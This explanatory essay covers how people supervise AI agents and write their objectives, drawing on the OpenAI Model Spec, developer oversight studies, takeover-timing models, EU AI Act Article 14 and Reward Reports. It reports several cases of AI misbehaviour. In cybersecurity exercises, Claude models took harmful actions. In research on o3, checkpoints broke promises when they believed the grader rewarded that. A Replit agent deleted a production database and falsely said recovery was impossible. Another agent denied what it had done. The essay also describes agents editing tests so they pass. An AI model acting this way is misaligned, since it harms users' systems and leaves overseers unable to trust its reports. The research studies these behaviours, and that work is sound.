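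Anthropic assessed another set of incidents, in which its Claude models took harmful actions while working on cybersecurity exercises. The models kept trying to solve their exercises, except in some cases where they tried to abandon the task, and they did not conceal what they had done. Like the courier driving across the flowers, they did damage while pursuing the stated goal. Mistaking a real system for a simulated one does not seem to fully explain this behaviour. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still went ahead. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to attack anything.

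An instruction given at the start of a long session can also lose influence as the agent reads more text, whereas a reward function applies equally at every step. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. After incidents led it to pause internal use of a new model, OpenAI turned the failures into tests. Models that did better on those tests also behaved more safely in use.

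### What training has already taught the agent

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's outputs. The training is meant to make the model do what people ask, but the model might instead learn to work out what the grader will reward. Ordinary testing can't distinguish these two kinds of model, because they behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people asked for.

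Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model's choice depends only on the task and its promise, the documents should make little difference.

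Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
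| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was honest when it believed that honesty would score well. A supervisor who saw only the 9% would have thought the model trustworthy. The same pattern appeared harmlessly when the documents described coding-style preferences. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on, while their choices in disputes that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. Training that specifically teaches cheating had a larger effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, it raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

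These models were unfinished, and the o3 versions had no safety training. The strength of the trend also varied between tests. However, Højmark and colleagues argue that standard alignment training may not remove the problem, because a model that correctly predicts its grader gets full marks, which leaves training nothing to correct.

Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly. On tests designed to reveal this behaviour, two of the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30–32% of runs but took the action the grader favoured in 39–42%, so they sometimes took that action without visibly mentioning the grader. A rule may therefore work in testing because the agent expects somebody to check, and work less well where nobody does.

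### Instructions and values in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 to deal more fully with requests whose wording doesn't match their purpose. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement in situations their instructions don't address, and must also stay faithful to human intent and oversight.

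*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises whose instructions count under the Spec: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. The rules also differ in strength. Only the Spec can contain "root-level" rules. A user can explicitly override a "user-level" principle, and even an implicit sign that the user wants something else is enough to override a guideline.

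Five values organise the guidance: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation and covers more than literal obedience. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that only follows its instructions literally fails in cases their author did not foresee, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI's solution is to let the model predict what the user would want on reflection and use that prediction to raise a point or ask a question, but the model may not treat it as a decision the user has already made.

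For example, if a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. As Mowshowitz reads the Spec, the model should then let them make their own mistake. People's values therefore guide how the model interprets an instruction and when it speaks up, but they don't entitle it to overrule a clear instruction within the boundaries.

Suppose the householder tells a language-model courier to take the quickest route because the parcel contains medicine. Under the Spec, the courier could mention that the quickest route crosses the flower bed, and it would cross if the householder confirmed the order. A cautious planner of the kind that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested would go around the flower bed based on its own inference. OpenAI's approach leaves the choice to the householder, but if nobody is there to answer, the courier has to act on its best interpretation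 of the order.

The revision also covers the situation in the two monitoring incidents. The model should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should report signs that oversight has failed. It should not get round a prohibition by delegating the act or doing it indirectly, and it should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. However, OpenAI moved the general principle of controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now override it, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

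Mowshowitz's main criticism is that in many of the new examples, several principles would support the same answer, so the examples show little about hard cases. The courier's first test yards had the same weakness, because they had no flower beds. An example settles what a rule means only if two plausible readings of the rule give different answers. Prasad and colleagues' tool uses this criterion to choose the cases it shows to people.

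OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect its Model Spec. A supervisor can use the Spec to judge whether an agent behaved as it should have, but can't rely on it to predict what the agent will do.

### How developers supervise coding agents

Programmers have more experience than most people of supervising agents through prose. In September 2026, Park and colleagues published a study of how programmers do this. They observed 19 developers, each with at least three years of experience, who used their own coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The developers then drew diagrams of how they had supervised the work. To see whether the result held more widely, the researchers also analysed 102 discussions, with 12,912 comments, posted on three Reddit developer forums between May and August 2026.

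Based on the diagrams, the researchers replaced Sheridan's five stages with seven. The last column shows how many passages they marked as relevant to each stage in a random sample of 30 discussions.

| Stage | What the developer does | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | States the goal, limits and signs of success, and revises them | 204 |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes | 73 |
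| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | 74 |
| Review | Reads the finished code, runs tests and tries out the result | 366 |
| Teach | Sends the agent corrections | 127 |
| Manual fix | Corrects the code by hand | 40 |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files, tests or rules for later runs | 230 |

A coding agent can read the plan, so the plan already serves as an instruction. Developers now teach the agent mostly by correcting it after a review, and they record what they learn in files that the agent reads on its next task.

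A third of the passages concern review and only 7% concern monitoring. These shares measure what people discuss, which may differ from how they spend their time. The selection also favoured discussions with many passages about supervision, so careless supervisors are probably underrepresented. The 19 developers knew somebody was watching them and had seen Sheridan's scheme before they drew their own diagrams.

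### Agreeing on a plan before the agent starts

Many of the developers tried to find misunderstandings before any code existed. Some asked the agent to interview them until nothing was unclear. Others had one model write a plan and another criticise it until the two agreed. One developer revised a plan with the agent's help until satisfied, and only then handed over the work.

It is safer for an agent to ask the developer about missing details than to ask for approval of its plan. People often accept temporal-logic rules that permit failure, and a plan in English may seem even more complete. Two models that agree may both have misread the instructions, because neither has the details the developer left out. One participant told Park and colleagues that a plan can't capture all of the developer's intent, and that the agent's guesses show up only in the finished work.

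Developers described plans that combine several of Miller's forms of instruction. The plans state goals and limits together, list files that the agent may change, and name things it must not start or rewrite. One developer recommends defining "done" in a single line: a specified test passes and nothing outside a specified file changes. Without the second condition, an agent could make the test pass by editing the test. Even with both conditions, it could write code that handles only the tested case, so somebody still has to read the result.

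Developers reported that strong plans let them leave agents alone for longer and correct them less. These are the impressions of people who had put effort into planning. Park and colleagues did not measure code quality or time spent, and they suggest testing whether more effort on the plan reduces later corrections.

### What developers watch and what they skip

Few of the developers watched an agent from start to finish. One read its output for a while, did something else, then came back and stopped the agent if something looked badly wrong. Another planned the next task while the agent worked, and a third sometimes watched YouTube. This is sensible if errors are easy to undo. It is riskier when an agent can delete data or change a system in use, because a review afterwards comes too late. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Replit coding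 agent that deleted a production database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible.

In reviews, developers looked for faults that tests don't catch, such as repetitive code, needless complexity and work that nobody had asked for. Many had other agents review the work first. Some used models from different companies, hoping they would miss different faults, or gave each reviewer one subject, such as security or gaps in the tests. The developer then reviewed work that had already passed the routine checks. As with two human reviewers, more faults get through if the agents and the human overlook the same things.

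Developers also replaced some written rules with code. One complained that an agent can read a written rule and then give it less and less weight as the session fills up. A hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point, is different because "it fires every time whether the model thinks it's relevant or not". For instance, a hook can run a test after each edit, so that the agent finds out about a mistake before building on it. Like other run-time checks, hooks work only for rules that can be expressed in code, such as "don't change files outside this folder". Someone still has to read the work to judge whether the agent followed a rule like "keep the design simple".

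### When to take back control

A developer who notices an agent's error has to decide whether it is a slip or the start of something worse. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a recorded session of a coding agent working on the Azure SDK for Java, a software library. The agent tried to open a script at the wrong path, although its earlier search had found the right path. Later it reported that a setup step was missing, but the code it had inspected contained that step. The researchers call the first kind of error an action incident. They call the second kind a state incident because it misrepresents the state of the project.

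Their model assumes that errors make further errors more likely for a while. This is called a Hawkes process. In its simplest form, the error rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tₖ)

where μ is the rate when nothing has gone wrong recently, tₖ are the times of past errors, and φ is the extra risk from each, which fades with time. The full model has one rate for each kind of error, and either kind can raise both.

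Suppose an agent makes one error per hour when nothing has gone wrong recently. Each error raises the rate by two per hour, and this increase halves every 15 minutes. Right after an error, the rate is three per hour, and an hour later it is about 1.1 if there are no more errors. On average, each error directly causes 0.72 others, which cause more in turn, for a total of about 2.6 follow-on errors. If careful checking halves the increase, the total falls to about 0.6. This prevents more than three quarters of the follow-on errors, because preventing one error also prevents any that it would have caused.

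The researchers fitted the model to real records to test whether past errors help predict later ones. In 163 coding sessions from five projects, it predicted the errors in held-out sessions better than a model that ignored the history. The gain in predicting their timing was 10.0 units of log likelihood (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6). In a second dataset of 950 runs on other tasks, the gain was 4.2 units per thousand decisions, which is modest given that about 30 of every thousand decisions were failures. The analysis was exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors were provisional.

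Even if one error predicts others, that alone doesn't justify taking over. Errors would also cluster if some tasks were harder than others, and then correcting one error would not prevent the next. The experimental evidence that errors cause later errors is mixed. Yan and colleagues cite a study in which models did worse after researchers inserted mistakes into their earlier steps, but the effect was absent in versions that reason before answering. The claim that checking reduces later errors is an assumption in the takeover model.

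The model has two modes. In one, a human directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how carefully to check. In the other, the agent works alone. The supervisor wants good progress and a good final result but pays for human work, checking, unstable quality and every handoff. A learning algorithm with a fading memory of past errors decided when to switch in a simulated project, with these results (higher is better):

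| Who is in control | Agent starts | Human starts |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching, with memory of when errors occurred | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent throughout | −98.1 | |
| Human throughout | | −96.0 |
| Approximate best, knowing the true error rates | −93.3 | −94.2 |

The scores have no natural unit, so their order matters more than the gaps between them. Switching with memory did better than leaving either party in charge. Without the memory, the algorithm still had a count of past errors, but when the human started, it did worse than a human who never handed over. A rule based only on a count, such as "take over after three errors", may therefore be a poor one, since three errors in ten minutes call for a different response than three errors in a week.

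The right amount of human control depended heavily on how much the agent's errors were assumed to raise later risk. When the agent started, the human was in control 46% of the time in the standard setting, 0.9% if errors raised later risk half as much, and 74% if they raised it one and a half times as much. A developer who doesn't know how large this effect is for their agent can't use the model to determine the right share of human control.

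It also assumes that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. The failed attempt to open a script produces an error message, but the false statement about the setup step looks like any other sentence in a report, and only someone who knows the code will notice it. OpenAI's second monitoring incident is even harder to detect because the agent denied what it had done. Yan and colleagues note that delayed detection would let errors accumulate and could make steady supervision more valuable. Their method sets the probability of a switch at each moment, not its exact time, so emergencies need a separate stop command.

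### Rare interventions and lost practice

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a further difficulty with taking over. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then spends most of the time on tiring monitoring and steps in only for the rare cases the machine can't handle. These are often the hardest cases, and the operator has had little recent practice. Operators of automated systems may therefore need more training than people who do the whole job by hand.

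A developer can lose both programming skill and knowledge of the particular program this way. Manual fixes accounted for only 40 of the 1,114 passages in the sample of Reddit discussions. Developers mostly made them when a change was small or when explaining it to the agent would have taken longer. This saves time, but making small changes does little to prepare a developer for a serious failure.

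Yan and colleagues' model assigns a handoff the same penalty whether the human last worked on the project an hour ago or a month ago. On Bainbridge's account, the penalty should rise with time away. If each follow-on error in the earlier example takes ten minutes to repair, checking that cuts the number of these errors from 2.6 to 0.6 saves 20 minutes. This is worthwhile for a developer who needs five minutes to get back into the code, but not for one who needs half an hour. The second developer has a good reason to leave the agent in control, but will then know the code even less well the next time.

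The simulations support the same conclusion. When the agent started, the human's share of the time fell from 76% to 14% as the fixed cost of human work rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value. If that cost depends on practice, a supervisor who minimises it from day to day may be unable to take over when needed.

Some developers in Park and colleagues' study deliberately did work that an agent could have done. One still made the difficult decisions about a program's structure, and others read the agent's code to keep their understanding of it up to date. Another periodically rewrote a risky function by hand, "just to keep the map in my head". Such work makes sense as training for taking over from the agent, though it would count as wasted effort in a model that ignores future effects. An organisation that expects its developers to step in could schedule this work instead of leaving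 it to individual habit.

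## Who answers for the specification

When the courier robot tramples a flower bed, it is doing what its reward function made worthwhile, so no part has malfunctioned. The designer left out a penalty for crossing the flowers. The operator could have halted the robot before it reached them. The company that released it chose the test gardens and decided how many robots each operator would watch. Any of the three could have prevented the damage, but the designer had the whole development period to test the robot in a garden with a flower bed, while the operator had only the robot's last few steps to stop it.

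Several people can be responsible to different degrees. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues this for military AI in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply these distinctions to the people who design, buy, test and deploy a system. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith is less culpable than one who ignored a known failure. By this standard, the courier's designer made a mistake by forgetting the flowers. Leaving the reward function unchanged after a householder has complained would look more like negligence, and the company would share the blame if nobody had the job of passing complaints on.

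Operators can also write part of the specification. For example, an operator who lowers the penalty for crossing flowers from 30 to 0 to speed up deliveries has rewritten part of the objective and should answer for that part.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what a person overseeing a "high-risk" system must be able to do, though it does not settle who pays for damage. The Act classes a system as high-risk either because of its use, for example in employment or law enforcement, or because it is part of certain regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the organisation using the system to take, or both. Overseers must have five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table shows how each applies to a courier that people supervise only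 through its reward function.

| Required ability | The courier's overseer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Knows the weights +20 and −1, but has no intended route to compare with the robot's |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | Has seen many good deliveries in yards without flowers |
| Interpret the output correctly | Sees a score of 16 for the route that damages the flowers and 12 for the one that doesn't |
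| Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Can change a weight, but this affects every garden |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Has no stop command, because a reward function doesn't contain one |

Scenario tests and previews can supply much of what the first and third rows lack. The second row is a weak requirement because people can know about automation bias and still be subject to it.

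The operator needs a separate override to redirect or cancel a single trip, because raising the penalty to protect one flower bed can stop deliveries to other gardens. The courier must also show its route before it sets off, because nobody can undo the damage to a trampled bed. Unlike an adviser, whose recommendations a person can still reject, a robot may cause damage directly.

A stop button alone isn't enough for the last row either. The designer also has to decide where the robot can safely stand still, which rules out the middle of a road, and make sure the planner gains nothing by avoiding the stop. Some systems, such as the Perseverance rover, are too far away for operators on Earth to stop in time, so they need their own checks.

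### When the rules apply

Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk because of | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| A listed use, such as employment, education or law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
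| Its role in a regulated product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original dates. A company that has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that changes one penalty in an existing robot would have to ask whether this counts as a significant change, since it may alter the robot's route in thousands of gardens.

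The courier is probably machinery, which the amendment moved out of the Act's general rules for high-risk products, so Article 14 will not apply to it directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, criticises this move towards separate rules for machinery. The Machinery Regulation already provides for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machines. According to the agricultural machinery association CEMA, the supervisor receives alerts from the machine and can stop and restart it.

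A planner with a badly chosen objective is also awkward to classify. Under the amended definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent risks to people or property, or whose "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. A route planner is meant to save time, and one that maximises a bad reward function has not malfunctioned in the usual engineering sense, so a manufacturer might argue that it is not a safety component.

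### Judgement in design or in the particular case

Article 14 assumes that a person can usefully intervene while the system is operating. Santoro thinks this is least true in combat, where the stakes are highest, because operators have little time and incomplete information. In Santoro's example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and a white van appears. Any rule for responding risks missing a real threat or attacking civilians, and reducing one risk increases the other.

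Suppose a commander considers an attack on civilians nine times as bad as a missed threat. To minimise expected harm, the system should hold fire unless the probability of a threat is above 90%. Santoro argues that doctrine and accountable leaders should set this balance beforehand, because operators under pressure cannot do so consistently. During operations, people should look for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, and step in if they find any. They should not be the main safeguard against individual wrong decisions.

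One objection is that combat is too varied for any model to have learned from similar cases. Santoro replies that a situation too novel for a model trained on extensive data is unlikely to be easier for one person under stress. This is persuasive in the case Santoro has in mind, where the operator has no more information than the system, but less so when the operator can see something the model leaves out, as the courier's operator can see the flowers.

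The essay also does not compare the two kinds of oversight experimentally. Judgement at the design stage is unreliable too. Although they were not under fire, about half of the experienced participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment submitted a reward function that failed in at least one layout.

The opposing view is that a person must be able to decide in the particular case, and it rests on fairness as well as accuracy. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) sets out the reasons for this view in public services. Judges and social workers apply laws with vague and conflicting aims to people whose circumstances no rule foresaw. Someone who faces a prison sentence can reasonably expect the court to consider their situation and to let them challenge the decision. Article 14's strictest oversight requirement covers remote biometric identification.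 With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Part of this dispute disappears if we separate the weights from the facts. In the white van case, the nine-to-one ratio is a weight that leaders can set in advance. Whether the van carries explosives is a fact, and a soldier who has just seen children climb out of it should be able to stop the attack. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can fix the weights in advance. A judge estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend but also decides how much that risk should count, which may depend on the defendant. Green therefore proposes that people alone should make decisions that need a lot of discretion when the algorithm is not trustworthy, and that an algorithm may decide mostly by itself when little discretion is needed and it has passed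 rigorous tests. The courier's choice of route fits the second description. Santoro would say that targeting can come close to it, but someone who thinks each attack needs its own moral weighing would disagree.

Moving judgement to the design stage also raises the question of whose judgement it is. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, write that under the AI Act, a safety team and its managers should find out which risks society accepts rather than decide alone which are morally acceptable. In mature industries, engineers may be able to look this up in an approved standard, but new kinds of AI have no such standard yet.

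### Duties that nobody can perform

Green's main criticism is that a duty to oversee can protect the people who chose the system. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, of which 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people could carry out the oversight described in any of these policies. The policies therefore make flawed systems look safe, and when something goes wrong, the person overseeing the system takes the blame.

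In Detroit, for example, police wrongfully arrested someone after facial recognition software produced a false match. All three companies behind the software blamed its users, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more careful, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to deploy such a system.

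Green also finds a contradiction in a ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consult a computed risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it has the influence that worried the court.

Overseers do sometimes succeed. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of its errors. Oversight may also improve if agencies ask people for their own decision before showing them the algorithm's, or require written reasons for an override. Green agrees that some improvement is likely but doubts that it will be enough, because agencies adopt an algorithm for predicting better than their staff and then rely on the same staff to find its mistakes.

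Another reply is that the AI Act, which was only a proposal when Green wrote, places most of the burden on organisations. The supplier has to make oversight possible, and the organisation using the system has to give overseers training, authority and support. This answers part of the criticism, since a supplier can't name a person and leave the rest to them. However, Article 14 does not mention trials to show that overseers catch errors. An authority could interpret the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" as including such trials. Green would make such evidence a condition of use.

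Simple arithmetic can sometimes show that a duty is unrealistic. Suppose one operator watches 20 couriers in turn for five seconds each, and a courier takes 20 seconds to cross a flower bed. A full round takes 100 seconds, so the operator will glimpse about one crossing in four. It would be unfair to blame the operator for missing the other three. The company can do this calculation before it assigns the job, and should answer for the result if it doesn't.

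Green proposes institutional oversight as an alternative for governments. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that any planned human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the City Council's approval. This kind of oversight makes leaders answer for adopting a system, but a council can judge the system's objective only if somebody has written it down.

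### A record of what the system optimises

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document for this purpose. A Reward Report has six sections: basic details of the system, the intent behind the objective, the people and institutions it affects, the technical implementation, the evaluation, and plans for maintenance. Designers have to explain how they chose and scaled the terms of the reward function, which failures they know of, and which measures they monitor but left out of the reward. They state how people can contest a decision and which events should trigger a review.

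The report includes a log of changes made after release and the reasons for them. Gilbert and colleagues worked with the designers of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 on an example report. Its questions include which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline and who can veto its public operation.

A record for the courier might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Author and approval | The designer who chose each number, the householders consulted, and the manager who approved the release |
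| Weights and reasons | +20 for a delivery; −1 per step, to prevent dawdling; −30 for crossing a flower bed, because householders would accept 30 extra steps |
| Measures outside the reward | Complaints, halts by operators, and parcels left at the gate |
| Tests | 300 gardens drawn at random and extra gardens with flower beds, with the version tested and every failure |
| Known gaps | Stays at the gate if the only route crosses flowers; risks a shortcut beside a bed if it saves a step and the chance of slipping in is below 1 in 30; has no term for toys or pets |
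| Who may change it | Operators may redirect or cancel one trip; only the designer may change weights, after new tests and with the manager's approval |
| Reasons for a review | An avoidable crossing, a complaint, or a new delivery area |
| Change log | Version 1 had no penalty for flowers; version 2 added it after a test in a garden with a bed |

The reasons are as important as the numbers. Engineers working on TCAS had to correct rules whose purpose nobody remembered, and a designer who finds an unexplained −30 will have the same problem. The reasons also help assign responsibility. If the record shows that the designer warned about flower beds and the manager released the robot anyway, the manager is more to blame.

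A record can't list a gap that nobody has noticed. The original designer could have filled in every entry without mentioning flowers, although a reader who saw that none of the listed test yards had flower beds might have asked about them. Gilbert and colleagues present examples of Reward Reports but no test of whether the reports prevent harm.

Who can read the record also matters. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion paper on public policy, names trade regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission among the intended readers and sees certification as the long-term goal. Developers may resist this, as Lepird kept the measures behind ACAS X's tuning secret. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a report could give a defined group of affected people the power to demand an audit. For the courier, this group could be the householders, who will know about a new flower bed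 before the company does.
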